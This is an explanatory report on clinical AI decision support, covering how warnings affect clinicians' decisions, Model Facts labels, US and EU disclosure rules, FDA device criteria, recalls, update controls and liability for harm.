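Gray and colleagues recommend natural frequencies and diagrams, but accept that the best format is unclear and depends on how comfortable the reader is with numbers. They found only one system whose developers had tested its explicit expression of uncertainty, an "unsure" result. The developers checked whether it reduced the number of missed cases. A hospital would also need to know what clinicians do with patients who get an "unsure" result.

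### Do warnings improve decisions or just add work?

Supporters of warnings argue that clinicians can correct an algorithm if they learn of a specific problem before they act. The apartment experiment and Penda's early experience with advice that came too late both support this. Critics reply that each warning takes time, and that a developer who knows about a fault should fix it instead of asking a busy clinician to catch it. Jabbour's recommendation that researchers find biased behaviour before a model reaches clinicians is closer to the critics' view.

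Ye and colleagues say that reviewing uncertain cases does not add to doctors' workload because it is already part of their routine. In one of their tests on skin images, most of the benefit came from reviewing 1% of the images, which would be ten a day in a clinic that takes 1,000. But no doctors took part, so the tests did not measure how long the reviews would take or how often doctors would get them wrong.

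Both sides could be right about different systems. In a hypothetical example, software gives 1,000 outputs, 100 of them wrong. It flags 60 of the wrong outputs with a warning and, by mistake, 90 of the correct ones. If the software showed no warnings at all, clinicians would correct 30% of the wrong outputs and accept all the correct ones. With warnings, they correct 60% of the flagged wrong outputs but also reject 10% of the flagged correct ones. They correct only 20% of the unflagged wrong outputs, because the missing warning reassures them.

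| Type of output | Number | Wrong decisions without warnings | Wrong decisions with warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, with a warning | 60 | 42 | 24 |
| Wrong, no warning | 40 | 28 | 32 |
| Correct, with a warning | 90 | 0 | 9 |
| Correct, no warning | 810 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 70 | 65 |

Clinicians have to read 150 warnings to avoid five wrong decisions. If each warning takes a minute to read, avoiding one wrong decision takes half an hour. That is well worth it to prevent a fatal overdose, but probably not to prevent a minor delay. If alert fatigue meant that clinicians corrected less than about 52% of flagged errors, down from 60%, the warnings would cause more wrong decisions than they prevented.

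An experiment that measured only the first row would make the warnings look very successful. To find out which side is right about a particular system, researchers need to measure several outcomes:

| Outcome | If warnings improve judgement | If warnings mainly add work and shift blame |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs with a warning | Clinicians correct many more of them | Clinicians correct few more of them |
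| Correct outputs with a mistaken warning | Clinicians check and usually keep them | Clinicians reject good advice, or stop reading warnings |
| Wrong outputs without a warning | Clinicians correct as many as before | Clinicians correct fewer |
| Response after several months | It stays about the same | It fades |
| Harm that follows a warning | The clinician usually had the time and information to prevent it | The clinician usually did not |

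The last outcome is most directly relevant to responsibility. If a nurse sees "unusual case" but has no way to learn what is unusual, the hospital can later say that the system warned her, even though the warning gave her no realistic chance to prevent the harm. Time per patient also matters, because dealing with warnings leaves less time for other patients.

Researchers can count an algorithm's benefits and harms separately if they give clinicians a mix of correct and incorrect advice. *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses* did this in 2021 with 22 doctors and 16 written cases. Half of the doctors saw an AI's list of ten possible diagnoses, which included the right one in eight cases but not in the other eight.

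Clinicians would soon stop trusting a system that was wrong half the time, so experiments with that many errors may underestimate automation bias. At a more realistic error rate of 5%, each doctor would have to review 160 cases to see eight errors. That is too many for one sitting, but a hospital could spread them over several weeks of ordinary work. It could randomly assign clinicians to see warnings or not. A specialist could check the flagged cases in both groups, and a sample of the rest, before anyone acted on a dangerous output.

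## Labels and laws: what developers must tell users

A hospital has to decide whether to buy a system, and where to use it, before the system can give warnings about particular patients. For those decisions, its staff depend on what the developer has written about the system's purpose, tests and known faults. Sendak, Gao and colleagues (2020), in *Presenting machine learning model information to clinical end users*, proposed putting this information on a one-page label called "Model Facts". They designed it for front-line clinicians, who need to know when to use a model's output and when not to.

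### The Model Facts label

The developers work at Duke University in North Carolina, where teams write such a sheet for their machine-learning projects. They modelled it on the product information for food and drugs. According to *Accelerating health system innovation*, the label contains:

- the model's name and version, and the place where it is used
- a summary of the model
- how it calculates the risk score
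- how it was validated and how well it performed
- uses and directions
- warnings
- other information.

An early Duke fact sheet for a model that predicts, at admission, whether an adult will die in hospital warned staff not to use the score to decide who gets an intensive-care bed or to limit anyone's care. *Prospective and External Evaluation of a Machine Learning Model* illustrates the danger with an earlier model, which learned that pneumonia patients were less likely to die if they had asthma. They were less likely to die because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used that model's score to allocate beds would give people with asthma low priority and so take away the care that had kept them alive.

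Testing the model's accuracy would not have revealed this limit, because an accurate model can still be used in dangerous ways. Duke's developers saw the need for a fact sheet after talking with staff about the different ways they might use the score.

### A label for an invented sepsis score

The table shows part of a label for an invented score. The middle column has the kind of wording developers often use, and the right column has wording that a nurse or doctor can act on.

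| Field | Vague wording | Wording a clinician can act on |
|---|---|---|
| Version and place | Sepsis score | Version 2.1, tested on general wards at North Hospital, January to June 2026 |
| Use | Helps identify patients at risk | If the score is 30 or more, examine the patient within 30 minutes |
| Patients | Performance may vary in some populations | Do not use for anyone under 18 or pregnant, because the tests did not include them |
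| Missing data | Results depend on data quality | Ignore the score if the last blood count is more than 24 hours old |
| Performance | High accuracy (AUROC 0.85) | Of 100 patients flagged, about 20 have sepsis. Of 100 with sepsis, the score misses 40, so a low score does not rule it out |
| Warning | Use clinical judgement | Do not use a low score to delay antibiotics or refuse an intensive-care bed |

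"Performance may vary in some populations" is true of every model in medicine, so it gives a nurse no reason to treat one patient differently from another. The wording on the right specifies a condition she can check, such as the patient's age or the date of a blood test, and the action to take.

Software should enforce some of these limits itself. It can read a patient's age and hide the score from a 15-year-old's record, which is safer than relying on a label that clinicians may not read or remember. But software usually can't tell why a doctor is looking at a score, so the warning about intensive-care beds has to be written. In interviews for *Understanding Clinicians' Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems*, clinicians said they wanted such information inside the software and available whenever they used it. They also wanted familiar terms, such as false positives,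 instead of developers' jargon.

### What US record software had to disclose

For two years, US rules required a much longer label. ONC, the health department's office for health information technology, certifies health record software. Hospitals and doctors need certified software to take part in a Medicare programme that affects their payments, according to The National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026). In 2024, 99% of hospitals and 91% of physicians had it, according to survey figures cited in Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026).

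ONC finalised a rule called HTI-1 in late 2023. From January 2025, it required developers to give users 31 "source attributes" for each predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, that they supplied with certified software. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) summarises what they covered:

- who built the tool and who paid for it
- its intended use and patients
- its known risks and limits
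- the data it learned from
- how the developer validated it, and how well it performed
- how the developer would maintain and monitor it.

The official text, ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2025), also required source attributes for tools that follow written clinical evidence. Developers of predictive tools had to manage risks as well as disclose facts.

HTI-1 did not require a tool to be accurate or even well tested. A developer whose tool had no external validation could state that the information was not available. That answer was still useful to a hospital, which could then test the tool on its own patients or buy a different one.

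In December 2025, ONC proposed removing these requirements as part of a larger deregulatory rule, HTI-5. The final rule, published on 28 October 2026, is milder in most respects, removing 14 of the 60 certification criteria instead of 34, but it keeps the cuts to AI disclosure. The source-attribute and risk-management requirements both end on 28 December 2026. Developers must still support user feedback about evidence-based tools and may continue publishing labels voluntarily, according to The National Law Review. Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026) reports that ONC's next proposal, HTI-6, may appear before the end of 2026, though nobody knows whether it will include new transparency requirements.

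### Which tools the FDA treats as devices

One of ONC's reasons was that the safety of algorithms is the FDA's job. However, the FDA regulates only software that counts as a medical device, and a law of 2016 excludes decision support that meets all four of these conditions:

1. It does not analyse a medical image, or a signal or pattern from a diagnostic device.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a guideline.
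3. It supports a health professional's decision or gives that person recommendations.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that he or she need not rely mainly on the software.

Chest X-ray classifiers and retinal screening algorithms fail the first condition, so they are devices. The Brigham's thyroid reminder would probably meet all four conditions, since any doctor can check that a patient takes amiodarone and has not had the thyroid test.

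The FDA revised its guidance on these conditions in January 2026. It now says it does not intend to enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, provided only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The fourth condition remains hard to meet in an emergency, when a doctor has no time to check the software's reasoning.

That condition also means that a developer who wants to stay outside device regulation has to explain the tool. The guidance recommends telling users, in plain language, what the software is for, which inputs it needs, how its logic works, which data and studies it is based on, and whether any of the patient's data are missing. But no certifying body checks those explanations, and Nonalgorithmic points out that many tools inside health records fall outside the FDA's review. For these, the remaining federal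 safeguard is a rule against discrimination, which does not require a developer to state how many cases of sepsis a score misses.

In January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance on AI in software that counts as a medical device, covering the product's whole life, including its labels. The agency recommends that manufacturers explain how the device uses AI, its inputs and outputs, how well it performed, including in subgroups, and its known limits. The draft includes an example model card. FDA guidance is not binding, even when final, so manufacturers can meet the legal requirements for device labels in other ways.

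### Articles 13 to 15 of the EU AI Act

The European Union, by contrast, requires disclosure by law. Its AI Act of 2024 sets strict requirements for "high-risk" systems. AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if an outside body has to assess it before sale. EU device law requires such an assessment for most software that informs diagnosis or treatment.

| Article | Subject | What the developer must do |
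|---|---|---|
| 13 | Instructions for use | State the intended purpose, the tested accuracy, circumstances known to affect it, the input data needed and, where appropriate, performance for particular groups |
| 14 | Human oversight | Design the system so that people can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or stop it |
| 15 | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Keep performance consistent over the system's life, make it resilient to errors and inconsistencies, and declare its accuracy in the instructions |

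Article 15 covers faults that arise when a system interacts with other systems, such as the error in Marta's kidney score after the laboratory changed its creatinine units. A developer could not excuse that error simply by pointing out that the formula was correct. Article 13 requires the developer to give the hospital instructions, and the hospital then has to pass the relevant parts on to its clinicians.

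None of this applies to medical devices yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws, such as medical devices. For systems that the act lists by use, it postponed them to 2 December 2027. In December 2025 the European Commission had also proposed moving medical devices to a part of the act where these articles would not apply to them directly. Device law already requires instructions for use and monitoring after sale.

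### What public records leave out

Developers can report on a label only what someone has studied. *FDA-cleared AI devices rarely have patient outcome data* (Shroff, 2026) summarises a count of 1,357 FDA-authorised AI-enabled devices. Only 34 (2.5%) were linked to a registered prospective trial, which follows patients forward from the start of the study. Only three had been evaluated on outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as death, illness or readmission.

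Researchers may have tested some of the other devices without registering a trial, and software that only sharpens an image may not need a study that measures deaths. Still, a hospital will rarely find evidence that an AI device improves patients' health, and for most products the label can at best include a measure of accuracy.

Public documents often omit basic facts about accuracy. In *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (2024), Muralidharan, Adewale and colleagues read the FDA's public summaries for 692 devices. About 82% of the summaries did not give the ages of study participants, and fewer than half gave detailed performance results. Only 3.6% reported race or ethnicity. The manufacturer may have given the FDA more than the summary contains, so a missing age range does not prove that nobody checked. But a children's hospital cannot tell from such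 a summary whether the device was tested on children.

In Europe, it can be hard to find out whether a product uses AI. Newsbeast (2026) describes a study of 1,546 software entries in EUDAMED, the EU's device database. The researchers identified 386 products with documented AI functions, only 28 of them from the database and the remaining 358 through other public sources.

### What recalls can and cannot show

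*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, a 2025 study in JAMA Health Forum, found that 60 of 950 authorised AI-enabled devices had been recalled, some several times, for a total of 182 recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Errors in diagnosis or measurement were the most common cause, and devices without reported clinical validation accounted for a large share of the recalls.

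These figures suggest that many faults were present at launch and that more testing beforehand might have caught them. They do not give a failure rate, because the 890 devices without a recall may be safe or may have faults that nobody has traced. The Brigham's broken lead-test reminder went unnoticed for 850 days, and a device that misses cases without any visible sign could also go unnoticed.

Recalls also depend on how widely hospitals use a product. Suppose one device gives a wrong result to 1 in 10,000 patients and has been used on a million people, while another is wrong for 1 in 100 and has been used on 5,000. The first produces 100 errors that someone might report and the second produces 50, so the first is more likely to be recalled even though its error rate is a hundred times lower.

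Two other kinds of failure rarely appear in these records. The recall system doesn't cover decision support that isn't a device. And if a hospital connects a sound product badly, it may correct the connection itself without the manufacturer or the FDA hearing about it. A recall also doesn't necessarily mean that hospitals stopped using a product, since a software update can resolve the recall.

### How a label goes out of date

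A label describes how one version of a model performed where it was tested. When Epic replaced version 1 of its sepsis model with version 2, the old accuracy figures no longer applied at hospitals that switched. AI Consult's published error rates would also stop applying if Penda replaced the language model the tool uses.

Labels can also become wrong when the software stays the same. Suppose the invented sepsis score's PPV of 20% came from wards where 5% of patients had sepsis, and the hospital then starts using the score in a short-stay unit where only 1% do. Its PPV there would be about 5%, meaning about 5 correct alerts in every 100 instead of the 20 implied by the label.

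A useful label needs a date, a version number and a list of changes that require a new test, such as a different laboratory system, a new group of patients or a retrained model. The developer and the hospital must tell each other about such changes. HTI-1 required developers to review their disclosures every year. After December 2026, a hospital that wants a yearly review will have to write it into the contract, as Nonalgorithmic and Legal 500 advise.

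### Change control plans

Updating a device can be slow because the regulator may need to review the new version. Farhad Abtahi of the Karolinska Institute in Sweden told Newsbeast that most AI-enabled devices are "locked" after approval and do not learn from new data. Every improvement requires retraining and validation.

The FDA lets manufacturers seek authorisation for future changes to an algorithm through a predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer describes the intended changes, sets out how it will test and introduce them, and assesses their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission for each one.

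For example, the maker of an X-ray classifier might plan to retrain it with images from new scanners. The plan could require a sensitivity of at least 90% on a reserved set of X-rays, and a specificity no more than two percentage points below that of the current version. If the retrained classifier failed either test, hospitals would keep the old one. Extending the classifier to children would fall outside this plan and need its own submission. The plan also cannot control what hospitals do, so it offers no protection if one starts sending the classifier poorly exposed images.

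### AEGIS: separate decisions about the new and old versions

Abtahi and other Karolinska researchers developed AEGIS and published it in npj Digital Medicine on 13 October 2026. The framework checks model updates against rules set in advance and sorts each proposed version into one of four categories. The table uses invented results to show how a hospital or manufacturer might apply these categories to a sepsis model that currently has a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 87%.

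| Decision | Invented result for the retrained model |
|---|---|
| Approve | Sensitivity rises to 66% and specificity stays at 87% |
| Approve with conditions | The same improvement, but the test included few patients over 85, so staff must monitor that group |
| Refer for clinical review | Sensitivity rises to 70%, but specificity falls to 80%, which means about half as many false alarms again |
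| Reject | Sensitivity falls to 50% |

AEGIS has a separate alarm that monitors the version already in use. This is the most valuable part of the design, because rejecting an update does not make the old version safe. Suppose a new laboratory test has lowered the accuracy of both versions. A developer who checked only updates would reject the new version and leave clinicians with a failing one. The alarm could alert the developer to investigate the old version too.

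The researchers tested the AEGIS framework on one model that detects sepsis in past intensive-care records and another that outlines brain tumours in MRI scans. Together, the tests produced every category of decision. They show that the rules can be run on two very different kinds of data, but a test on past records can't show that patients would be safer. The result also depends on people choosing sensible thresholds beforehand. According to Newsbeast, AEGIS supports manufacturers' decisions and does not replace regulatory approval.

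### Reporting errors to ECRI

A hospital that finds a fault can help others that use the same product, but only if it has somewhere to report the fault. ECRI, a US patient-safety non-profit, opened its reporting network to AI errors in August 2026 (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*). Healthcare providers can use it to report AI-related risks.

Such a network could collect reports of failures that never lead to a recall, including bad connections and faults in software that isn't a device. If five hospitals reported that an alert stopped after the same upgrade, a sixth could check its own alert before patients missed a test. But like recalls, these reports depend on somebody noticing the error first. ECRI also couldn't calculate an error rate from the reports without knowing how often clinicians used each tool.

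The quality of a report depends on what the hospital saved. To reproduce an error, an investigator needs the software version, the data it received, its output and what the clinician saw. If the developer has since updated the model and nobody kept these details, it may be impossible to tell whether the model or the hospital's connection to it caused the error.

### The arguments over mandatory disclosure

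ONC defended removing the source attributes. According to Nonalgorithmic, it found that clinicians rarely opened the model cards during care and that the cost of compliance discouraged investment. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* adds that ONC cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility. The health department expects HTI-5 as a whole to save about $1.55 billion, though that figure includes savings from many requirements unrelated to AI.

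Most of those who commented on this part of the proposal opposed it. Some replied that the main readers had always been the hospital committees that choose, buy and monitor software, not clinicians on a ward. This is a strong reply, because model cards may be useful to a committee that reads them once before a purchase even if clinicians rarely use them at the bedside. The American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep the requirement, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* (2026). The California Department of Justice (2026) called the removal a step backwards for accountability.

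Removing the duty also moves work from developers to hospitals. In 2025, 95 organisations used version 2 of Epic's sepsis model. If each spent 20 hours obtaining the same facts, the total would be 1,900 hours for information that the developer could write down once. ONC expects developers to invest their savings in new technology rather than lower their prices, so hospitals may not get a discount to cover the extra work.

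The critics of disclosure are right, however, that no study has shown that the 31 attributes prevented harm. A developer can fill in every field and still tell clinicians nothing they can use. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2026) asked for a more practical standard set of disclosures, including the intended users and patients, exclusions, known failure modes and the common situations in which a tool misses disease. The last two would be the most useful for finding where a tool starts to fail, but they are also the hardest to supply without the kinds of tests that exposed the chest X-ray shortcuts.

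Some problems appear only when someone checks a system in use. Nonalgorithmic describes a Medicare pilot in which software helps decide whether to approve payment for treatments. In Texas, the software approved 62% of requests. Clinicians' reviews raised the share to 84%, which means they reversed more than half of the software's decisions to withhold approval. The public learned this because the government had monitored the companies and a lawsuit then forced it to release the records.

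The US government now seems to favour monitoring over disclosure before use. The National Law Review's *CMS Releases Expansive Clinical Super Intelligence Roadmap* (2026) describes a non-binding plan from the Medicare agency, which proposes to judge clinical AI by whether it is "better than today" and emphasises checks after installation. But monitoring works better with disclosure, because a hospital that measures a sensitivity of 50% needs to know whether the developer promised 55% or 85%. The strongest case is therefore for a short mandatory label that gives purchasers figures they can later check against their own patients.

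### Who is responsible when a limit causes harm

Disclosure also affects who is blamed for harm. In November 2026 the American Medical Association, which represents US doctors, published a brief that gives physicians, developers and healthcare organisations distinct responsibilities for clinical AI. Vaidya (2026), in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*, reports the association's argument that doctors should not be expected to protect patients from harm by AI when they cannot control much of how the software is developed and installed.

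The AMA has an obvious interest in limiting doctors' liability, and its brief is a policy position, not law. Courts will still decide who pays for an injury. But the principle fits the failures that researchers have traced. Take the invented sepsis score again, and suppose that a patient with sepsis gets a low score:

| What went wrong | Who could have prevented it |
|---|---|
| The developer knew that the score missed most cases in transplant patients, but left this off the label | The developer |
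| The label required a new test after any change of laboratory system, but the hospital skipped it | The hospital |
| The label and the screen both warned that the blood count was too old, and the doctor had time to order another but relied on the score | The doctor |
| The label mentioned old blood counts on its third page, and the screen showed only the score | Mainly the developer and the hospital, which chose what the doctor would see |

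A hospital and a developer can agree on many of these duties in their contract, before anyone is harmed. The contract can require the developer to announce each new version and report known failures. It can also require the hospital to retest the score after changing a laboratory feed or starting to use the score in another unit.
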